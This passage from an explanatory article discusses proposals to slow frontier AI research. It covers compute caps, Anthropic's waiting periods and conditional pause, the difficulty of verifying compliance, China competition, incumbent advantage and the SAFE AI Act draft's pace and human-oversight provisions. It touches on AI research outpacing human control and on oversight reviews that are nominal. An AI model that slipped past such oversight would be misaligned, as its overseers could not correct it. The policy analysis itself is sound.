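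Lifland and colleagues want to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, such a cap would also slow work done with older models. As a rough estimate, the formula Tadepalli used for software progress implies that halving research computing would slow progress by about 27 percent for as long as the cap lasted, if research labor stayed the same.

### Why companies want rules that bind their rivals

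In July 2026, before either of Amodei's essays, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and adds that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

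The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These people decide how fast to go, and they say that competition limits their choices, which is unusually good evidence for the competitive reading of the human speed limit. But they may find it convenient to blame competition for choices they would have made anyway. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, who earlier proposed a leash for AI systems, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

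Signing did not commit anyone to a particular speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, another signatory, as explaining that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. On this view, an imposed speed limit would slow the growth of the gap between machines and their overseers, but it would not bring AI research back to a human pace.

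In its June essay on AI building itself, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For a joint pause, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Any one laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company leads.

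Anthropic's promises since then go somewhat further than these conditions, because it has accepted its 14-day wait and pretraining delay without waiting for anyone else. They are also small enough that a leading company can probably bear them. If research goes twice as fast with a new model, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back a week per model, while the 60-day wait it recommends for everyone would set it back a month.

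### Catching a company that cheats

Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips, electricity and data centers it needs also have ordinary uses, and anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The company cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but acknowledges that countries took decades to build the methods and trust behind such treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic still understates how hard the technology will be to control.

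A waiting period is in some ways harder to verify than a pause. Inspectors checking a pause could look for large training runs, but during a waiting period the laboratory's computers keep running. Inspectors would have to know which model the researchers were using and what for, which they could not learn from satellite images or electricity bills. They might find out if they had access to the company's internal records, provided these were complete and the company could not alter them.

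Amodei's main answer is to place independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun doing this with METR, and Amodei compares the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. The critic David Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot penalize the company for it.

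Publicity may still have some effect on a company that markets itself as careful. Amodei says rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates cited them as a reason for choosing the company. This pressure works only for practices that candidates can see and care about. Few engineers would probably choose an employer based on whether a model waited 14 days or 10.

Governments could add the penalties, and the American government has already shown that it can hold back a product. Parekh recounts that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Customers notice when a public model disappears, much as traders notice when an exchange closes, but a model used only inside a company has no customers. A government would still need inspectors there.

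### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic acknowledges that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Suppose a foreign laboratory is eight months behind the American leaders and makes all its progress independently. A waiting period that set the leaders back 126 days would use up about half their lead.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. In the example, the leaders would then lose less than half of their lead, though nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China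 back, such as restricting chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

These replies support a delay of months better than one of years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. No one has tried a pause, and the two disagree about whether it would make China more willing to negotiate or just more likely to win.

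Another objection is that established companies would benefit from stopping everyone else. One blogger wrote in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would be convenient for a company that would keep earning billions of dollars while its competitors stopped developing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

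The objection that such rules favor incumbents applies more strongly to a pause than to a waiting period. Anthropic's version of the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays the leader but not companies that are still catching up. This also makes it easier for rivals to close the gap. A waiting period that covered every developer would better protect the leader's position, but it would look more like a rule written for incumbents. Testing and embedded evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its budget, unless the law exempts developers below a certain size.

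Anthropic's record in Congress gives its critics some support. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and argued that it might make it harder to block a dangerous model. Amodei takes a stricter position in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company with mixed motives can still propose a useful rule, so lawmakers would do better to judge the rule by whether it binds the company as tightly as everyone else.

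### The pace provisions in the SAFE AI Act draft

Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, the bill would introduce civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, while leaving states free to adopt stronger rules. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

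The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, regulate the pace of AI development. Under the provisions quoted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into building frontier models. It could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

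This would be the first American bill to directly address the speed of AI development. A limit on resources, such as research computing, would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because officials can count chips but would have to agree on how to measure what a model can do. A capability limit might also repeat the problem with China's circuit breaker. A company that thought it was nearing the limit might rush to finish a model before the rule applied, or avoid tests that would reveal how capable its model was.

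The provision on human oversight comes closest to turning the human speed limit into law. Its effect would depend on what CAISI counted as meaningful oversight. If a researcher had to approve each new training run but had only a minute to read the plan, the company would comply even though the review was nominal. CAISI could make the reviews more than nominal by requiring companies to show how often their reviewers catch planted errors.

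The draft partly meets the conditions that have made trading rules last. It would cover every frontier developer under American authority, penalize violations and place government evaluators inside the companies, who could test models before internal use and before release. Two rival bills would rely on independent organizations for testing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three could bind a laboratory in China.

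Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic reported in June that the length of software tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If that trend continued, models would be handling tasks about 23 times as long by the time the pace rules applied. The Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately after the bill passed. Those orders could stop a model that already looked dangerous, but they would not slow the routine improvements that led to it.
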